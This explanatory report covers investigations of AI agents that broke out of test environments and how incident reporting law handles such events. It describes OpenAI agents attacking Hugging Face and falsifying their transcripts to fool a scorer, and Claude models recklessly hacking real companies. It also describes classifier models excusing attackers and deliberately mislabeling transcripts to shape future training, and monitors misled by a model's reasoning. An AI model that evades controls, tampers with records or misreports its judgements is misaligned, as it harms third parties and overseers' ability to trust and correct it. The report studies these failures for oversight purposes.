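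The investigators did most of the labelling with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents involved also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol went through the full set of transcripts twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one, gave it a subcategory where one applied, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model, which METR calls analysis agents, then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones and wrote summaries. The investigators read as many of the summaries and underlying excerpts as they could, but they didn't have time to go through much of the analysis on some topics, including how the agents organised themselves into teams.

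The results depended heavily on how strictly the model applied a category. Under a narrow reading, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. One analysis agent drew up 56 categories for the messages, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into them. Terra could not reliably tell attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the automated scorer, so METR merged the two groups.

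Manual checks found both omissions and false findings. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten results, of which only three to six were real. The search for falsified transcripts missed several cases the investigators already knew about. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

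The most useful check was whether the transcripts were complete. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They randomly sampled messages, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack, and could identify the agent that wrote the message for only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. Most of the activity was therefore missing, and even perfect labels would have described an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. An analysis agent traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in that set, and METR concludes that those agents produced well over 95% of the messages. That is probably right, although the result is also compatible with a true figure just under 95%.

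### When the classifier accepts the agent's excuse

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board the attacking agents used to coordinate. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

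METR found no clear case of the model lying in its analysis, but is not confident it would have noticed one. Even without intent to mislead, an overly charitable classifier is a problem because it affects some findings more than others. The transcripts clearly show that agents tried to tamper with records, often in the agents' own words. The finding that they meant to fool the automated scorer and rarely considered deceiving humans is less secure, because it depends on the same model having recognised deception of humans, which it had trouble doing in the case of the malicious code change. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression as the investigators, which is some support, but their monitoring of the transcripts was still under way.

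### Falsified records and limited access

Agents had disguised their commands in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, and notes that a successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. It considers such a falsification unlikely, because it would expect to have seen some cases of intermediate skill as well.

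Even a factual label, such as whether an agent opened a file, is unreliable if the agent can change how the transcript records its actions. A developer needs to compare the transcript with a second log that the agent cannot alter.

The investigators did not discover until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified records. If OpenAI had kept to the two days it first planned, their report would have missed this.

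METR also lists limits that more time would not have removed:

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 to 13 July. Earlier message boards and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems were out of scope, as was the question of how training had produced the behaviour.
- The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and told them that its own researchers had no access either.
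- They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

The investigators state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. They also acknowledge knowing that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

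The second limit matters most for classification. The investigators could read that an agent had joined the attack because its task was impossible and others were taking part, but they could not test whether it would have refused if the task had been possible or if it had been alone.

### Anthropic's first category

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own security tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

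The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Claude was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

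Anthropic classified all this as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the test.) Anthropic argued that the models had been misinformed, had treated real systems as part of the exercise, and had not pursued goals of their own. It was also encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped.

### What changed the category

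In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that reading and called the behaviour misaligned. It describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. The other is recklessness, in which it continues even when this could cause harm.

The transcripts of the three incidents had not changed, and Anthropic had already reported some of the most damaging facts in July. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then talked itself out of the idea that this was the real internet. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and kept going. But in July, as Anthropic now concedes, it had judged what Claude believed solely from what Claude said it believed. By September, its researchers had run experiments that did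 not depend on the model's own account. The most important ones used Mythos 5:

| What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the incident, the model's reasoning clearly did so for 1% of its actions |
| Told the model that its answer to a follow-up question would stay private | It admitted possible real-world harm 27% of the time, up from 13% |
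| Added evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package | It wrote that the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but went on to act outside the test environment as often as before, about 45% of the time |
| Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package |

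Two differences between the separate copies and the original model weaken the first result. The copies saw each tool result without the preceding context, which included Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. A model that relies on its instructions has some reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as part of a simulation. The copies also had to answer the question, whereas the original model could ignore it and did so for 27% of its actions.

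The third result is much harder to explain away. The researchers changed only the evidence, leaving the model's instructions and history in place. The model became far more likely to acknowledge that the target might be real, but no less likely to act. If it had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, more doubt should have led to fewer attacks. The experiments are therefore better evidence of recklessness than of biased reasoning.

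Anthropic also looked in the model's internal activity for signs that it doubted it was in a simulation. Of 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, 44 showed an internal signal that the environment was real. The tools used can produce false readings, and the researchers treat the result as weak evidence.

Whether Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system depended mainly on permission. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time that the model was authorised. Adding proof that the company was real barely changed how often the model went on to access the system. A notice forbidding access cut the rate from 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero.

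The clearest correction to the July report concerned the internal research model. Anthropic had found it somewhat reassuring that this model stopped by itself. The researchers then reran the model many times from just before it stopped, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the good behaviour reported in July may have been luck.

Some of the new evidence supported the original category. When the researchers gave the research model an approved way to abandon a broken task, the model used it every time, within a few turns of losing its target. The fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, also supported the category. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to quit, failed because the test software was misconfigured, and tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's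 machine and read someone's personal information.

The incidents therefore had two causes. The September assessment still describes the configuration error as the immediate cause, but adds that the error exposed a second failure in the models. Under a classification scheme that allows only one cause per incident, Anthropic would have had to discard one of them, as it nearly did in July. Someone reading only the July label would have fixed the network connection but not the models.

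### What the models did and what people did

The July review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs, and the fourth incident among them, while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. Claude identified the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

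This result is only partly reassuring. Finding all four known incidents is statistically compatible with a search that detects only about 40% of such cases. These four may also be easier to find than most, since a less thorough search had already caught three of them. And a scan for internet access would miss misconduct that took place entirely inside a test.

People made the final judgement about the category. The researchers worked mainly by reading what each model did and the reasons it gave. They also designed the experiments but left most of the scoring to model graders, and Anthropic acknowledges that they could not check every grade by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, which is sensible because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both conditions. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a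 model to believe something, or how much its own account should count.

One of Anthropic's tests measured the problem METR had encountered in the malicious code change. The researchers showed the Mythos 5 transcript to an existing Claude Opus 4.8 monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

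However, removing the reasoning can also make failures harder to detect. In the research model's transcript, the monitor caught the incident largely because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. A monitor that saw only the actions would probably have missed it. Running the classifier both with and without the reasoning costs about twice as much, but reviewers can then look closely wherever the two results differ greatly.

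Anthropic was still classifying its own models' behaviour, with its own models as graders. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and access to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. In July, Anthropic had said the planned review would include the ability to run the models involved, which would let METR repeat the experiments that changed the category. METR could not do this at OpenAI. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers were getting the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as employees, for use in safety reviews.

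### An experiment on labels with consequences

A classifier might also choose a label because of its consequences. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated experiment in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, and nobody used the labels to train anything.

The researchers took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. It had declined, for example, to help run a system for monitoring citizens or an experiment meant to distress AI models. Other models had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant" with the operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant", because Sonnet had refused in every transcript. In the main version, the prompt added that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would serve as negative examples in training, to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

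| Condition | Claude Mythos Preview: wrong labels | Claude Opus 4.8: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" transcripts become negative examples | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" transcripts become negative examples | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| First condition, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| First condition, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The first two rows have the same transcripts and the same correct label, so the difference must come from the stated use of the label. Some of the written reasoning mentioned that use explicitly. One model wrote that the literal answer was "non-compliant" but that giving it would teach future models not to refuse, so it answered "compliant".

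Part of the error came from an ambiguous question. Even with no stated consequence, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time, often by treating an ethical refusal as compliance with some higher rule. A stricter definition mostly ruled out that reading, but the low error rates in the last two rows do not mean that the models had become good classifiers. Under the stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave no usable label in 75.6% of its answers, and Lynch and colleagues found that most of these were deliberate refusals. Opus 4.8 was the exception, giving the correct label 92.2% of the time. When the researchers kept the original definition but allowed the models to decline, the Claude models mostly did, and none gave the correct label.

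Models from other companies had far lower error rates in the main condition, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are safer judges in general, because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend and did not search as hard for subjects that might sway the others.

The experiment does not show that anything similar happened in METR's or Anthropic's investigations, but it suggests some easy precautions. Investigators can leave the purpose of the label out of the prompt, define the categories precisely, and let the classifier decline to assign a label. They can also have it label a sample of cases twice, with opposite stated consequences. If the labels change, the classifier is unsuitable for that question.

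### Did the volume leave any alternative?

Albergotti treats the Hugging Face investigation as a real-world test of using AI to keep AI in check, and concludes that it "came up short". He quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, who half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. METR concedes that it could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the most serious objection. If models did cover for one another, this method would fail in the cases where an investigation mattered most.

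METR agrees that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but says a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. Albergotti estimates that the transcripts contained as much text as 10,000 novels. One person reading the equivalent of a novel every working day would need about 40 years to finish them, and the three investigators had a combined 18 working days.

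The reply justifies using models to search the transcripts, but not accepting their conclusions with so little checking. By the same estimate, an average transcript is as long as eight novels. Ten people could read 30 randomly chosen transcripts in full in about five weeks and compare their labels with the model's. Thirty transcripts are too few to measure rare behaviour, but enough to show whether the model regularly missed or excused common behaviour. The investigation was short of people and time, but OpenAI decided how much time it had.

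A model from another developer could have provided a further check, since some of the agents GPT-5.6 Sol judged were copies of itself. OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have avoided that problem by running an open model on its own computers. The open model might still have shared some of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors.

In Anthropic's case, the volume of material justifies using models only to search the transcripts. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, but the four incidents consist of seven runs, the longest with about 2,000 actions. A small team can read all seven in full and decide for itself whether the models were misinformed, reckless or both.

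## Reporting to regulators: who decides the category and on what test

Reporting laws depend mostly on how much harm an event did and who built the system, so whether Claude was misinformed or reckless has little bearing on whether Anthropic had to report the break-ins. The company classifies the event first, and if it decides the event isn't reportable, the regulator may never hear of it.

Reporting duties for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) are new. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted any, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, but the United States has no general federal duty. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to tell anyone unless the event also triggers another law, such as the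 rules on leaks of personal data (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026).

### The duties and when they start

| Law | Who must report what | Deadline | To whom | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | Not in practice |
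| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models: serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in the 24-hour case the police or another suitable authority | Yes |
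| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities | From the start of 2027 |

The dates for New York and Illinois come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), which describes both states' definitions as essentially the same as California's. New York's law also created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

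Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to take effect in August 2026, the law firm Hunton reported when the European Commission consulted on guidance for it. The EU then passed the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The 2-, 10- and 15-day reporting deadlines should therefore have no systems to apply to before December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the same date for a related duty to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights.

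Article 55, the EU duty that matters today, applies to the developers of the models, not to the companies that build hiring software on them. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers must report incidents whatever their revenue, but some of the law's other duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year.

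The company in the invented file review would not have to report anything under these laws. It did not build the model, and an agent that reviews code is unlikely to count as high-risk. The model's developer would have to report the double payments only if they amounted to "serious harm to property" under EU law.

### Who makes the first call, and whether a model can make it

Article 73 places the main responsibility on the provider, which may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadline starts to run once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline therefore depends on the provider's own view of the cause, often the hardest judgement to make. US securities rules have a similar weakness. A public company has four business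 days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, but only if it determines that the incident is material to investors.

Neither the AI Act's definition of a serious incident nor the reporting clause of Article 55 addresses whether a company can leave the classification to a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a long summary of the California bill, doesn't address it either. Under SB 53, a report has to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It doesn't have to state who or what classified the incident, so a model could write the whole report.

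The company still answers for what the model writes. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had tested its classifier against human reviewers could probably rely on this exception. It would be harder to defend relying on an untested one, given that four of the eight models in MIT's pilot did worse than chance when they rated systems' risk levels under the EU AI Act. (That was a different task from deciding whether an incident is serious, but it required the same kind of legal judgement.)

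A model can also affect when the reporting period starts. Suppose an automated monitor flags a transcript on 1 March and an engineer first reads it on 25 March. If the company "discovered" the incident when the monitor flagged it, California's 15 days ran out before anyone had read the transcript. If discovery requires a person, a company can delay its deadline by leaving alerts unread. Counting from the flag would prevent that delay, but it would give the company a reason to set the monitor to flag less.

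*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. That was fairly quick after detection, but the police counted from the tip itself and complained of a delay of about two months.

### The Hugging Face attack under California's test

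SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Most of them require harm on a scale that OpenAI's agents did not cause when they broke into Hugging Face in July:

| Kind of incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury | No, because there was no death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the damage was far too small |
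| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No. The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguable |

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law also lists the kinds of conduct that count, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The agents did both, so their conduct fell short of the definition only in scale.

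Only the clause on deception is seriously open to argument. The agents disguised some of their commands, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring, but the disguises were mostly aimed at an automated scorer. The bill's exception for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. That is narrower than the description in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, which says the law covers incidents "outside of an evaluation". OpenAI designed its test to find out whether models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would falsify records.

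That leaves "materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition gives no measure for this, so two careful lawyers could reach different answers. About 700 agents had joined an attack on an outside company, which is a good reason to think the risk had increased, but all the falsified records that investigators found were small and obvious.

California officials decided the attack was not reportable. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither statement specifies which condition the attack failed to meet. Snow also spoke before the evidence most relevant to the deception clause, METR's findings about the disguised commands, became public in late August.

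An earlier version of the bill might have covered the attack. The Assembly committee's list of changes made to satisfy opponents includes narrowing some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". If the clause on loss of control had not required death or injury, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes that his broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered it.

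Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the threshold for reporting. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so they will gain little from their shorter deadline. An earlier draft of New York's law would not have helped either because, according to Sidhu and colleagues, it tied reportable incidents to harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

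Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An absence of reports could mean that developers are fully complying and no event has met the definition, or that they are widely evading the law. The state can't tell which without another source of information. SB 53 provides two such sources by letting members of the public report incidents and by protecting certain employees who disclose violations.

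### The Hugging Face attack under the EU's test

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Like California's, this definition mostly requires actual harm. But serious harm to property is enough, and the Act sets no minimum amount for the damage.

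OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta argue that the definition of a serious incident may not cover the attack, because the attack did not lead to any of the four results in the definition. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes the opposite view but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which supports Herbosch and Bastians, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding.

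The case for a duty to report depends mainly on harm to property. The agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and used stolen credentials, and a company that has to rebuild servers and replace passwords has suffered a loss. It is harder to decide whether that loss was "serious". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, which industry has criticised. Taylor Wessing lists permanence among the factors for judging harm to property, which would count against reporting damage that Hugging Face could repair.

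The clause on fundamental rights may fit one of the other incidents better. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read someone's personal information on a third party's machine. If that person was in the EU, the access might have breached data protection law. The definition could therefore require a report on this incident but not on the Hugging Face attack, which was far larger.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act applies to tests. It exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during internal testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore argue the incidents fall outside the Act. The counterargument is that the developer's duty to assess and reduce risks also covers internal research, and that the agents did their damage on other organisations' computers. The second point seems stronger, since Hugging Face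 was not taking part in OpenAI's research.

OpenAI may have reported the incident without believing it had to, so its decision to notify does not settle any of this. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company in doubt can report at fairly low legal risk.

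### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office continued to pursue the matter after the notification. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

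OpenAI and Anthropic had both supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Months after the attack, the Commission still had to ask the companies how many incidents there had been and where these had affected the EU. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

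No formal proceedings had begun by early December, although several news reports in October described this as an investigation, and Fischer and Presta wrote in late November that the Office had opened one. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, and could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

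If the European Commission opens proceedings, it will have powers that METR's investigators lacked. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give the Commission technical access to a model and how it can appoint independent experts. Anthropic changed its classification only after rerunning its models, so this kind of access could be more useful than documents. But it would not let the Commission test the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI has kept that model shut down.

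### Reasons to choose a milder category or a later date

A company that decides an incident is reportable must send a regulator its reasons in writing. If it decides the incident isn't reportable, it sends nothing, and the Assembly committee's summary mentions no requirement to tell the state how it reached that decision. Regulators can therefore see when a company reports an incident unnecessarily, but usually not when it wrongly fails to report one. SB 53 reduces this problem slightly by requiring large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but a published method doesn't show how the company applied it to a particular case.

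The penalties also differ. California's lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. Under the AI Act, a company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, 3% is $600 million. If that company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected cost of not reporting would be up to $60 million in the EU and $100,000 per violation in California. The California figure is probably less than the company would spend on lawyers after filing a report.

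A company that controls the timing of its reports can delay them, as two cases show. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta recount that it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. In the other case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

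Neither case proves that a company deliberately picked a milder category. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since early findings are often wrong and a company may want to be sure before it alarms a foreign government. But the people who run a breached system need to know before the investigation is finished, because they may have to fix the vulnerability or check what else the intruder touched. A company can report within days what its agent accessed and explain the cause later.

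A category reported by a fixed deadline can still be wrong. Under a 15-day deadline, Anthropic would have filed its July classification of the break-ins, which it withdrew in September. SB 53 allows a developer to amend a report when it learns more, but this appears to be optional, since the committee's summary uses the word "may". Unless a law requires corrections, the regulator can be left with the first category, which is based on the least evidence.

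Companies sometimes report more than they have to. OpenAI notified the AI Office despite doubt over whether it had a duty to, and Anthropic told the US government when one of its models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website instead of a practice copy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53. A company that expects an incident to become public anyway has good reason to describe it first. This incentive is weaker for incidents that outsiders are unlikely to find.

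Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some organisations reasons to avoid reporting, and recommend making reporting less burdensome and adopting strong rules on conflicts of interest. An open letter that Uuk summarises argues that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

### A federal definition that does not require harm

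In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents. But in late November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

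The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator put in place to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the company.

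The Hugging Face attack fits this definition easily, because the agents left their test environment against OpenAI's intentions. The visa applications appear to fit too, although no law in the table above would obviously require a report on them. The definition suits this kind of event better than California's because it depends on whether a control failed. The developer can often establish that from its logs on the first day, without waiting to see whether anyone was hurt.

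But the definition also requires a judgement about cause. If an attacker's hidden instructions were the main reason for an agent's behaviour, the event is not a control incident. Hoefer considers this distinction sensible, and for research it probably is. A company with a short reporting deadline, though, might not know which category to use because it isn't sure whether a web page manipulated its agent. Reporting the event first and settling the cause later would avoid this problem.

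Under the practices, which are voluntary, companies should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the causes and strengthen the controls before restarting the system.

### Proposals to widen and verify reporting

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published the most detailed list of reforms in its September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief begins by noting that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government testers, breached companies and voluntary disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

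Its first recommendation is to make companies report near misses. NIST's practices already define a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near misses are more common than disasters, so regulators could use the reports to see which safeguards keep failing before anybody is hurt. But Sidhu and colleagues note that no widely adopted system tracks near misses in AI, and that existing monitors already produce more alerts than people can easily check. If companies had to report every near miss, they would use models to find and sort them, and the regulator would need to know how often those models were wrong. A duty to report only a few observable events, such as an agent reaching a network it should not have been able to reach, would be easier to apply consistently than one based on "foreseeable risk".

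GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would close the gap that lawyers have found in the AI Act's research exemption. One objection is that companies deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and having to report it every time would discourage testing. California's deception clause offers a reasonable answer, because it exempts behaviour that a test was designed to elicit but not other failures during the test. Under this approach, a developer would have to report an agent that attacked a real company during a test, but not one that attacked its simulated target.

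The third proposal is to require **independent investigations** of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which neither California nor the EU does now. OpenAI voluntarily let in METR's investigators, who agreed at its request not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, who thought the investigators did a good job but had not really covered OpenAI's organisational failures. A legal duty would stop the company from choosing the questions. It would also remove METR's worry that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. However, investigators would see commercially sensitive information, and there may not be enough qualified people with no ties to the company. Limiting the duty to a small number of serious cases would reduce both problems.

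Two further recommendations are that developers should have to preserve specified data and that there should be more reliable ways to tell whose agent carried out an action. Without these, a company that suffers a break-in may not know whom to ask for an explanation, and the developer may have deleted the transcripts by the time anyone asks. Keeping every transcript indefinitely would raise privacy problems, because many contain users' data. A developer could instead keep its test transcripts for a fixed period and preserve other records only once a monitor or a complaint has flagged them.

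GovAI would also require developers to make plans to fix the failures. Someone would check that developers carry out the plans and would share the lessons across the industry. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting beyond the developers of large models to businesses that run downloaded copies, because a company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can't see what other people's copies do.

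A common form could help when one incident has to be reported to several governments, because it would make the reports easier to compare. The OECD's common reporting framework uses the organisation's own definition of an AI incident, which covers harm to property even if the harm isn't serious, so it would probably include the Hugging Face attack. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can usefully coexist because people use them to answer different questions, but that conflicting legal definitions cause problems because each one determines what somebody is obliged to do. A common form would not by itself cover near misses, which the OECD counts as hazards, or change who decides whether to fill it in.

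California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new AI safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and relies on the government to verify it. The paper lists how to triage incident information among the choices the state must make early. So far, the system relies more on trust than on verification, because the state can't check classifications that companies don't send it.

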